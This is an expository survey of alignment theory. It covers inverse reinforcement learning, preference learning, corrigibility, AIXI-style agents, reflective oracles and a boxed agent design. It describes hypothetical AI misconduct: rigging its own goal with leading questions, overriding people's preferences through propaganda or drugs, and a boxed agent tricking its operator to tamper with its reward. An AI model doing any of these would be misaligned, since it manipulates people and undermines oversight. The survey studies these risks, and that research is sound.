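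Seeing the same person in several environments helps. If the learner had watched them with both couriers, and sending a parcel was worth 1 each time, the two averages would show that both rewards are 1. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolved the ambiguity for one kind of noisy behaviour and showed that data from several environments can reduce it. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data with different blind spots leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, but they add that most kinds have similar blind spots if the environment stays the same.

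### How errors in the model of the person spread

The results so far assume that the learner knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect any model of this link to be free of error, and ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward. They derive exact conditions for how far real behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had set out to do the same. The size of the error in the model is a poor predictor of the error in the inferred reward, as two cases show.

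Suppose the learner sets β, the person's reliability, to twice its true value. Behaviour depends only on β times the value of each action, so the learner infers rewards half as large as the true ones. Halving every reward doesn't change which action is best, so the error does no harm to the plan. It does harm if the learner compares the inferred rewards with something on a fixed scale, such as a penalty for interrupting the person with a question.

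An error in the discount can be much worse. Suppose a person discounts by 1 percent a day and is indifferent between a reward of 1 today and some outcome a year from now. The outcome is then worth 1/0.99³⁶⁵, or about 39. A learner that assumes 2 percent a day concludes that it is worth about 1,590. As long as the outcome stays a year away and the learner plans with the same wrong discount, the inflated value and the wrong discount cancel, and the learner recommends what the person would have chosen. Here too, a new ability exposes a mistake that could not be seen in behaviour. If the learner finds a way to bring the outcome about tomorrow, it will be willing to give up about 40 times as much for it as the person would.

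The assumption is easy to get wrong. Skalse and Abate note that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a constant discount rate, while behavioural research suggests that people's discount rates fall as the delay gets longer. They also review work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that misunderstand which options a person has. For example, if a guest takes tea because nobody mentioned the coffee, a learner that assumes the guest knew about both would conclude that the guest prefers tea. Freedman and colleagues found that this kind of mistake is catastrophic in some cases.

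### Behaviour fixes only a pair

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a learner that tries to learn both what a person wants and how they choose. The paper represents the person by a planner p, a function that takes a reward R and returns behaviour π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The learner knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and looks for a planner and a reward that produce it.

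Any reward whatever will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. Some of the wrong pairs are very simple:

- The reward is zero, and the planner returns π whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

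Every correct pair also has a wrong counterpart, in which the sign of the person's true reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before using it. On this account, the commuter dislikes everything they appear to like and always fails to avoid it. A machine that used this pair would always work against the person. One that used the reward of 1 for whatever the person does would aim to keep their behaviour exactly as it is, including their mistakes.

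A scientist would normally reject such theories as contrived and choose the simplest that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can generate π, by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But each of the pairs in the list takes only a few lines more than π itself, so all of them are about as short as a fitting pair can be. The reversed pair differs from the right one by two minus signs. ("A few lines" depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right pair is shortest. The proof assumes a language in which operations like reversing a sign are short.)

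They also conjecture that the right pair is much longer. The right planner has to include, for example, how much the last digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for goods, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures and individuals also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so even complete knowledge of π leaves many details to settle.

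A Bayesian simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the right pair is 100 bits longer than a wrong one, the odds against it start at about 10³⁰ to 1. Both pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observation never changes those odds, as with Belot's nickel and dime. The danger remains even without the conjecture. If the right pair and its reverse differ by ten bits or fewer, the odds between them never exceed about 1,000 to 1 either way, and no amount of observation will settle whether the person wants something or its opposite. Observing the person in more environments solved the courier problem, but it doesn't help here because the planner already covers every environment.

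People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few modest ones, with enough data, would be sufficient for learning preferences.

Designers could assume that, in simple choices whose consequences people understand, people choose what they prefer more often than not, and have no steady favourite when they don't care. This rules out both the zero reward and the reversed pair. The learner could then use simple choices to find out what someone wants, and harder choices to find out how they make mistakes. But a smoker who wants to quit and usually smokes anyway breaks the assumption, and the learner would infer that they want to smoke. The smoker's behaviour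 might never reveal the error. The learning may now converge, but its answer is only as good as the assumption, which can't be tested on the same data. The theorem of Milli and colleagues on when a robot should obey relies on an assumption of this kind, that the robot has a correct model of the human's errors.

Examining how a decision-maker works internally might provide more evidence about their values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want Bob to win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The call fits both explanations, but an algorithm that estimates her chances from the cards is visibly different from one that uses Bob's manner. Telling them apart requires knowing what the algorithm's variables represent, which is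 also a hard problem in a human brain.

### Values that change, and machines that change them

All of these theorems hold the reward fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead make the person's reward function part of the state of the world, so that it can change, including through the machine's actions. They compare eight definitions of alignment with such a person. Each definition either allows influence that the person would not want or makes the machine too cautious.

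A small example shows why it is hard to choose. Someone values an evening of reading at 3 and an evening of videos at 1. An app can leave them alone for 100 days or promote videos heavily. If it promotes videos, they watch them from the start, and after ten days they value a video evening at 5. The app has all these numbers, and they are exact.

| | Leave them alone | Promote videos |
|---|---|---|
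| Judged by their preferences at the start | 100 × 3 = 300 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Judged by their preferences each evening | 100 × 3 = 300 | 10 × 1 + 90 × 5 = 460 |

Both ways of scoring the outcome are reasonable, but they lead to opposite choices. Most people would probably use the starting preferences and call the campaign manipulation. But suppose the choice is between cartoons, which a child values at 3, and violin practice, which the child values at 1 now and at 5 after ten days of lessons. The numbers are the same, yet here the starting preferences seem to be the wrong standard. An app that acted only when both scores improved would never offer the lessons. In both examples the machine has nothing left to learn about the person, so a guarantee that it will learn their preferences doesn't determine what it should do.

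Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020) showed in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* that a machine that is still learning its goal can also steer what it learns. Suppose the owner from the opening example wants either a tidy desk or a catalogue of old letters, with equal probability. The robot would score 9 for tidying, which it does well, and 2 for cataloguing, which it does badly. Its designers tell it to adopt whichever goal the owner names. If it asks a neutral question, its expected score is (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5, but a leading question that always gets the answer "tidy the desk" raises that to 9.

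Now suppose the leading question annoys the owner, which takes 1 off the score. The robot still asks it, because 8 is more than 5.5. But the question gives the robot no information, so it would have done better on either goal by tidying the desk without asking. The 2020 paper calls a learning process riggable if the learner can push it in this way towards a goal that is easier to achieve, and proves that such a learner may take actions that are worse under every goal it is considering.

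Its remedy is to make the goal depend on a fact that the robot's actions cannot alter, such as what the owner wanted before the robot spoke. A leading question then yields no information. If the robot asks one without penalty and then tidies, it expects only 4.5, because tidying is the wrong job half the time, so the neutral question is now the better choice. The remedy works as long as the robot has the right model of how answers depend on wants, so it again depends on knowing the planner. It also ties the goal to the owner's earlier wishes, so if the owner later changes their mind for good reasons, their new wishes may not count.

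Armstrong and Mindermann describe a harsher version, in which a machine can completely override someone's preferences, perhaps with propaganda or drugs. Suppose the person's life is worth 10 by their own standard if the machine leaves them alone. The machine could give them a new goal that is easy to satisfy, which would make their life worth 100 if the new goal counts as their real preference, but only 9.5 by the original standard. Even if the machine thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the new goal is the real one, overriding is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so it overrides them. If the person isn't fully rational, the machine can gain even when it is certain of their original goal, by turning them into a better maximiser of that goal.

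Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls the wider problem performative target shift. For instance, widespread use of AI might gradually make people more willing to let AI act on its own. Later systems would then meet a standard that earlier systems had helped to lower. This could happen without any single machine intending it, so a rule against deliberate manipulation would not prevent it.

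### Whether a good start is enough

Many researchers accept that a machine will begin with a flawed idea of what people want and hope that the flaws will shrink. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives the best-known version of this argument. Christiano argues that a machine that knows the overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better. It will therefore help to correct itself and will build successors that are closer to what the overseer wants. He describes a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes, which means designers would have to get the machine close enough, but not exactly right.

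In Christiano's argument, a machine doesn't need a deep model of human values to predict that people don't want their robot to lie to them or to keep running after they press the off button. Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to a mind would stop it from converging on corrigibility. He also says that a machine that has learned corrigibility from data is still exposed to ordinary failures of learning. A machine that defers only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals is in a worse position, because a slight difference in goals would make the two adversaries.

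*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* makes a similar claim for machines that learn values, provided they meet certain requirements. The machine must be willing to change its own goals and must care about what people want when it does so. Each round of changes must also make progress on balance without carrying the machine out of the basin. The post notes that a machine cannot use its current goal to decide whether to replace that goal, because it would always decide not to. Soares and colleagues started from the same obstacle. The requirements assume most of what the argument was supposed to establish, and the last one assumes convergence outright.

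A learner that starts close to the truth does not always converge to it. In the example by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, an agent with a slightly wrong base rate moved away from the truth about its own ability whenever its beliefs came near it. When a learner is choosing between a reward and its reverse, its beliefs do not change at all. Particular machines may still have a basin around the truth within which they converge, but someone has to show this using the machine's actual hypotheses and data.

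Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks that in practice the corrections will stop too early. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake and soon fix every leak they can find there. Whether the ship survives an ocean storm after ten years of wear depends on how well they understand the differences between lake and ocean, which they won't learn from more tests on the lake. For an AI, the storm corresponds to the period after it has run large research projects, reflected on its own motives and helped to redesign itself. As a rough illustration, if a system starts with 8 units of error that tests reveal and 2 that they don't, and each round of fixes halves the error that tests reveal, then after ten rounds that error is less than 0.01 but the total is still just over 2.

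Gillen thinks the machine's help would not change this much, because an honest machine would be guessing about its future behaviour just as its developers are. Training against each bad example may also hide the cause without removing it. Gillen agrees that better tools for examining a model's internals, and a better understanding of how training affects behaviour in new situations, would improve the odds somewhat. His conclusion that this route is "near guaranteed to fail" rests on his own count of flaws that could slip past testing, and he acknowledges that such a search can overestimate the risk. The argument about hidden errors is convincing without that count. It means that a falling error rate in tests is weak evidence of convergence unless the tests resemble the conditions that matter.

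A different objection is that the overseer may also be wrong. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) argues that a person and a corrigible machine form a system whose values may be distorted by ideology, a dislike of hearing counterarguments or carelessness with new technology. For this system to end up with good values, there would have to be another basin of attraction around the person's true values. But if that basin exists, a machine that only learns values might converge on them too, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage. One reply in the comments is that corrigibility at least makes a wrong answer less likely to become permanent. Dai doubts this, because the overseer's bad habits of thought could make their mistakes permanent on their own.

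### When there may be no single answer to find

Dai's argument assumes that people have true values to converge on. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) question a related assumption, which they call the axiom of rational convergence. It holds that rational people under ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics through discussion. They consider this axiom optional and doubtful, and would rather design AI for societies in which disagreement lasts, with standards that vary by community and context.

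Learning theory gives some support to their doubt. Evidence brings learners together when their hypotheses predict different observations. Two people who agree on every fact but disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety may predict the same observations, so there may be nothing they could observe that would bring them closer. They might still come to agree through argument, or by growing up in the same place, but the convergence theorems do not cover that.

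*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any method that optimises a formal representation of human values will fail to stay aligned as systems become more capable. One of its main premises is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If that is right, no utility function can represent them completely. In a standard example from philosophy, someone finds neither of two careers better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one would make it the better choice, but often the person still finds neither better. A utility function cannot reproduce this pattern because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

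A machine could instead hold a set of utility functions and prefer one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still act when the rankings conflict, so it will use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision does not scale. Spizzirri describes the options fairly but overstates the problem they pose. A machine that asks only about serious conflicts is roughly what the designers of the off-switch game wanted. And if neither career is better, picking one at random is not a mistake by either standard.

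Spizzirri also argues that facts about what people choose never entail what they ought to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann had already connected their theorem to this is-ought gap, which goes back to Hume, but drew the milder conclusion that a learner needs some normative assumptions. The theorem supports the milder conclusion, because it shows that behaviour alone is not enough to identify values but leaves open whether adding a few good assumptions would be enough.

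A learner that assumes a single set of values is misspecified when raters' values differ. Suppose 60 percent of raters firmly prefer answer A, 40 percent firmly prefer answer B, and a system treats all the ratings as coming from one noisily rational person with β = 1. The system will converge on A being better by log(60/40), or about 0.4, which describes a nearly indifferent person and fits none of the raters. A crowd of nearly indifferent people would have produced the same totals. In principle, the system can tell a divided population from an indifferent one if it records who gave which rating and asks each person more than once, but it must still decide how to handle the disagreement.

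Großmann reviews a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling (2025) to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, without requiring everyone to share the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. The move may still be worth making, because people can check as they go whether a system followed an agreed procedure. Under the theorems on planners and rewards, they cannot confirm from behaviour alone that a system has found their true values.

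## Theorems on learning an unknown world

A machine that knew exactly what people valued would still have to learn how its actions affect the world. The most general theory of such learning concerns idealised agents that may face any environment a computer program could simulate. These agents start with the true environment among their hypotheses (realizability), so when they fail, it is because one of the other three conditions doesn't hold. But realizability also fails once the environment contains the agent itself or other agents as powerful.

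### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from rewards. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write its choice at step t essentially as

aₜ = argmaxₐ Σₑ maxₐ Σₑ … maxₐ Σₑ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

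- aₜ, eₜ and rₜ are the action, percept and reward at step t, and m is the last step the agent cares about.
- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability the agent gives to a whole series of percepts if it takes the listed actions.
- Each Σₑ adds up the percepts that might come next, so likelier futures count for more.
- Each maxₐ is a later choice, which the agent assumes it will make as well as it can. The argmaxₐ at the front picks the best action for step t.

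AIXI learns through ξ, the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p that prints those percepts when it receives those actions. Length is in bits, so a program ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Programs that fail to reproduce the past drop out of the sum, which has the same effect as Bayes' rule. Suppose only two programs still fit, one of 10 bits with probability 0.8 and one of 12 bits with probability 0.2. If the shorter one predicts a reward of 1 for pressing a button and the longer one predicts 0, AIXI's expected reward for pressing it is 0.8.

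A prior like this predicts very well. On any sequence that a deterministic program could generate, it makes a number of wrong predictions that is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest such program, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) recounts. Writing the programs in a different language changes that limit only by a constant. Part of this result carries over to AIXI, because its estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the true value. The result does not extend to actions that AIXI never takes, and for those the effects of a bad prior may be permanent.

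### A prior that forbids experiments

Leike and Hutter show this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Pick any policy π that a program could follow, such as doing nothing, and scale rewards so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing forever after the agent's first departure from π. The new prior is

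ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. After rescaling, ν has probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has ε/(1 + ε).

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so the odds between them never change. Departing from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) overall. Following π is therefore the only optimal action whenever the agent expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.01, an agent that expects 0.02 from doing nothing will do nothing, even if another action would actually yield 1. It will act only if the value it expects from doing nothing falls to about 0.01.

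The prior ξ′ still gives every computable environment positive probability, so realizability holds, but identifiability fails because the agent avoids the one experiment that could distinguish ν from ξ.

Leike and Hutter think this prior should count as unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes it. One candidate is to accept only programming languages that short programs can translate into an ordinary language and back. However, with ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to run any ordinary program, and the reverse translation is short if π is simple. The rule also depends on which language is chosen as the ordinary one.

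Other priors cause different problems. Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so all policies look equally good until the lifetime ends. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior that stops a resource-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

The standards by which theorists had called AIXI optimal don't help distinguish good priors from bad ones. Under one standard, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes other policies. Another standard averages a policy's reward over all environments, weighted by a prior, and under some priors a policy of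 doing nothing scores close to the best.

The result is weaker in simpler settings. An agent that cares only about the next reward isn't deterred by a threat about later ones. Bayesian planning also becomes optimal if the agent can always get from any state of the world to any other, sees the state fully and looks ever further ahead, because those conditions rule out traps.

### Agents that try everything

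More exploration would overcome a dogmatic prior. The usual standard for enough exploration is asymptotic optimality, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens to agents that meet it. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability one,

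V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

Here hₜ is everything that has happened before step t, V^π is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on, and V* is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. A weak version requires only that the gap between V* and V^π vanish on average over time. Both versions compare the agent with what is still possible, so an agent stuck in a trap satisfies both, because no policy could do better from there. Low regret is much harder to achieve because it compares the agent with what was possible at the start.

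AIXI does not meet even the weak version, because a Bayesian agent may permanently stop exploring, as in the earlier example of the untried machine. In Cohen and colleagues' version, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially gives a 50% chance that the date will never come, and it discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. After a failed try at step 100, it gives a 1 in 103 chance that the date is still to come, so trying again is worth at most 0.46 per step, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. Taking the safe action reveals nothing about the date, so the agent never switches back, and if the date was step 101, it forgoes half of the available reward forever.

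Other agents do meet the standard. Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. It draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Inq explores at random, more often when it expects to learn more, and is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts the future at a constant rate. Leike and Hutter considered only deterministic policies when they earlier listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible.

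Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will with probability one either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable kind of situation in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. A program must be able to carry out the plan and recognise the situation. The theorem also assumes that the real environment is computable and that it contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's prospects never approach maximum reward forever.

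The proof first shows that the agent tries every such plan infinitely often. Suppose that it carried out some one-step plan three times and then never again, though the right situation kept recurring. A second environment could match the real one until the fourth attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment too, so the agent must also become optimal there. The agent never makes the fourth attempt, so it behaves the same in both environments and gets the same rewards. But in the second environment, each time the situation recurs, the agent could get a future worth 1 by making the fourth attempt, while the value it can expect from its actual behavior stays below 1 by some margin. This gap never vanishes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

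The same argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If an agent completes the first nine steps of a plan infinitely often, it infinitely often reaches a point where the tenth step might lead to heaven, so it must keep taking that step too.

The event could be the agent's own destruction. Each time the agent tries a plan that risks this, it survives with probability at most 1 − ε, so its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that bound is about 37 percent after 1,000 attempts and 0.005 percent after 10,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself. They add that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that ability. It might not suit a very well-protected agent either.

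A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, for opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even if there is a heaven. Since the theorem holds for any event, it also covers irreversible harm to people, which an agent's designers may fear more than the loss of the agent. However, it gives no date for the fatal attempt, which could come long after any period that matters in practice because Inq explores less and less often.

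### Explore or stop

An agent in a world with traps therefore faces a dilemma. If it keeps exploring while a trap remains within reach, it will eventually fall in. If it stops exploring, it may never learn that something better was available. A child who wonders whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, for example, has no safe way to find out.

Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, but the dogmatic prior makes it hard to tell when. An agent that wrongly fears hell behaves the same way and sees the same things as one that rightly fears it, so an observer can't use their records to tell them apart. Whether stopping is wise depends on the prior, which exploration was supposed to correct.

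The usual way to avoid the dilemma is to assume that every mistake is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues warn that this is unlike assuming well-behaved noise in a statistical model, where a slightly wrong assumption usually does little harm, because assuming recoverability leaves out the catastrophes. They propose letting a trusted mentor do the exploring.

### An agent inside its own world

So far, the agent's hypotheses have included the true environment. AIXI can do this because it is separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game. It sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how it chooses. A real machine, however, runs on hardware that other things in the world can damage or reprogram.

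Demski and Garrabrant argue that realizability is a problem in principle for an agent that is part of the world. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and that model would also have to include the agent's own thinking. AIXI has a similar problem despite its unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses are all programs, and no program can compute what AIXI does, so its prior leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI.

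An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its percepts, as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea in almost the simplest possible environment, which repeats each action back as the next percept. They show that for some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never reliably converge on this pattern. Rescaling the predicted probabilities so that they always sum to one fixes the failure in deterministic environments, but whether any fix exists for random environments is an open question. The actions that cause the failure are chosen by a hypothetical adversary, and the agent might never choose them itself, but nobody has proved that it won't.

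### A grain of truth

The same problem arises in game theory when players try to learn one another's strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, where no one can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem assumes realizability, here called a "grain of truth", which means that each player's prior must allow for the strategies the others actually use.

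The theorem rests on an older result about prediction, restated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). If a learner gives the true process any positive probability, its predictions about the entire future converge to the correct ones. This holds even if the process changes over time or includes other learners, as long as one of the learner's hypotheses describes how it changes.

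Finding such hypotheses is difficult. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts with a case where it can be done. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is another of the same form, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be a strategy neither has considered.

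Adding the missing strategy doesn't help. Meulemans and colleagues explain that if player 2 adds player 1's strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and so does its best reply. Player 1 then needs to add that new reply to its list, which changes player 1's best reply in turn. From the start, the list has to contain the best replies of players who use that same list.

Nachbar (1997, 2005) proved that for many games no list can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set them out as follows:

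- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: the list stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- Purity: for every random strategy on the list, there is a deterministic one whose every move the random strategy would make with at least some fixed probability.
- Consistency: the list always contains a nearly best reply.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who could predict a deterministic opponent, and acted on the prediction, would win every round. Both players can't win every round, so if both are deterministic, at least one fails to predict the other or to act on the prediction.

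### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues get round this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. It answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability above p?", where T may also query the oracle. The oracle can answer some questions at random, which avoids paradoxes of self-reference. For example, a program could query the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to give, and then give the other. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers at random, the program gives each output half the time, so neither output is more likely and both answers are acceptable.

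An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β, whose values V lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2

and asks whether this is above one half. The answer is yes if α is better and no if β is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and so the agent acts at random. This is how players who only ever maximise their reward can end up mixing heads and tails.

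The list of strategies that programs can compute with the oracle's help therefore includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best replies of Bayesian players who consider every strategy on the list. The list violates the purity condition. With the oracle, one can write a strategy S that at step t does the opposite of program number t. Every deterministic strategy on the list has a number, so at some step it makes a move that S would never make.

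The 2016 paper did not fully prove that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the proof, so Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium if they know the game they are playing and share an oracle.

Players who don't know what game they are playing may not reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players are unknowingly playing matching pennies. The first, who wins on a match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but their dogmatic priors make both fear that any change would lead to hell, where they would get the minimum reward forever. Both have a grain of truth, and both correctly predict what will happen.

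If all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply tends to one in any computable game, even if they start without knowing that other players exist. But Cohen and colleagues' negative result also applies to Thompson sampling. In a game with traps, players can fall into one and still satisfy the convergence guarantee, as long as they play nearly best replies from then on.

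### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print a series of answers that eventually settles on the right one, but with no sign of when it has settled. This is an improvement on AIXI, which may be even harder to compute. A learner that used such an oracle would therefore rely on convergence both for its beliefs about the world and for the calculations behind each decision.

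The players must also share an oracle, because many reflective oracles exist and they can give different answers to borderline questions. Wyeth and colleagues call this a critical assumption that is hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of one culture or the parts of a single mind. The solution also depends on exact ties. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that if someone adds small random amounts to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies, exact ties almost never occur, and the players fail to learn. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this because their list is countable and leaves out almost all such payoffs, and the oracle can make the remaining values tie exactly.

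Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of a single universal predictor called a reflective universal inductor.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the oracle | Any program's chance of outputting 1 | The predictor's own probability for the next bit |
| Planning | Any distance ahead | A fixed number of steps ahead |
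| Agents with different priors | Can share one oracle | Each prior needs its own oracle |
| Programs that never finish | The oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | Their missing probability is left out |

They prove that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior, but not that it is unique. Their definition doesn't require the oracle to be computable in any sense.

Their agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do and cooperate, where an agent following standard game theory would defect. With a grain of truth, these agents converge to behavior that is nearly optimal given their own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to them. Those beliefs are guaranteed to match the real similarities only under further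 conditions.

All of this work assumes unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

The newest result, from Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), allows hypotheses based on rules that cover only part of the data. For example, every second bit might copy the one before, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. The proof builds a hypothesis that uses the rule to predict the bits it covers and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. An oracle ensures that the predictor's hypothesis class includes this hypothesis. The hypothesis and the predictor make identical forecasts on the uncovered bits, so any difference in their total loss comes from the covered bits.

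For the copying rule, the predictor therefore gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most K + C times, where K is the length of the rule in bits and C is a constant. This holds for any sequence that obeys the rule, however strange the rest of it is. If a rule gives only upper and lower limits on a probability, the predictor's forecasts approach that range. So a predictor with an oracle can learn the regular part of a world that it could never model as a whole. Kusum's theorems cover only prediction and do not establish which actions would be safe while the predictor is still learning.

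## Guarantees obtained by asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed that an agent avoid traps by leaving exploration to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that can act in the agent's place. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and in the limit it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. Later work has tried to use the same idea to prove more than an asymptotic guarantee.

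### A boxed agent that is safe eventually

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that should have no incentive to seek power over the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, prints text for a human operator, and receives a reward that the operator types in. It maximizes only the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so that reward is settled before the agent's actions can affect anything outside.

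A human mentor explores for whole episodes at a time, with a probability proportional to how much the agent expects to learn. This limits the mentor's workload, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. If the probability p equals the expected information gain, each episode yields at least p² units of information on average. An agent with 100 units left to learn can therefore expect at most 10,000 episodes in which p is 0.1 or more. The agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's if the agent's prior includes both the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

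The agent also needs a correct model of its reward. Its history may fit equally well with a model in which the reward is what the operator types and one in which it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later altered that number. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to models that use more memory during an episode, and assume that any sufficiently accurate model needs extra memory to track such outside effects. They prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on harmless models tends to one as the penalty on memory becomes more severe. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and until it happens the agent may be acting on a harmful model.

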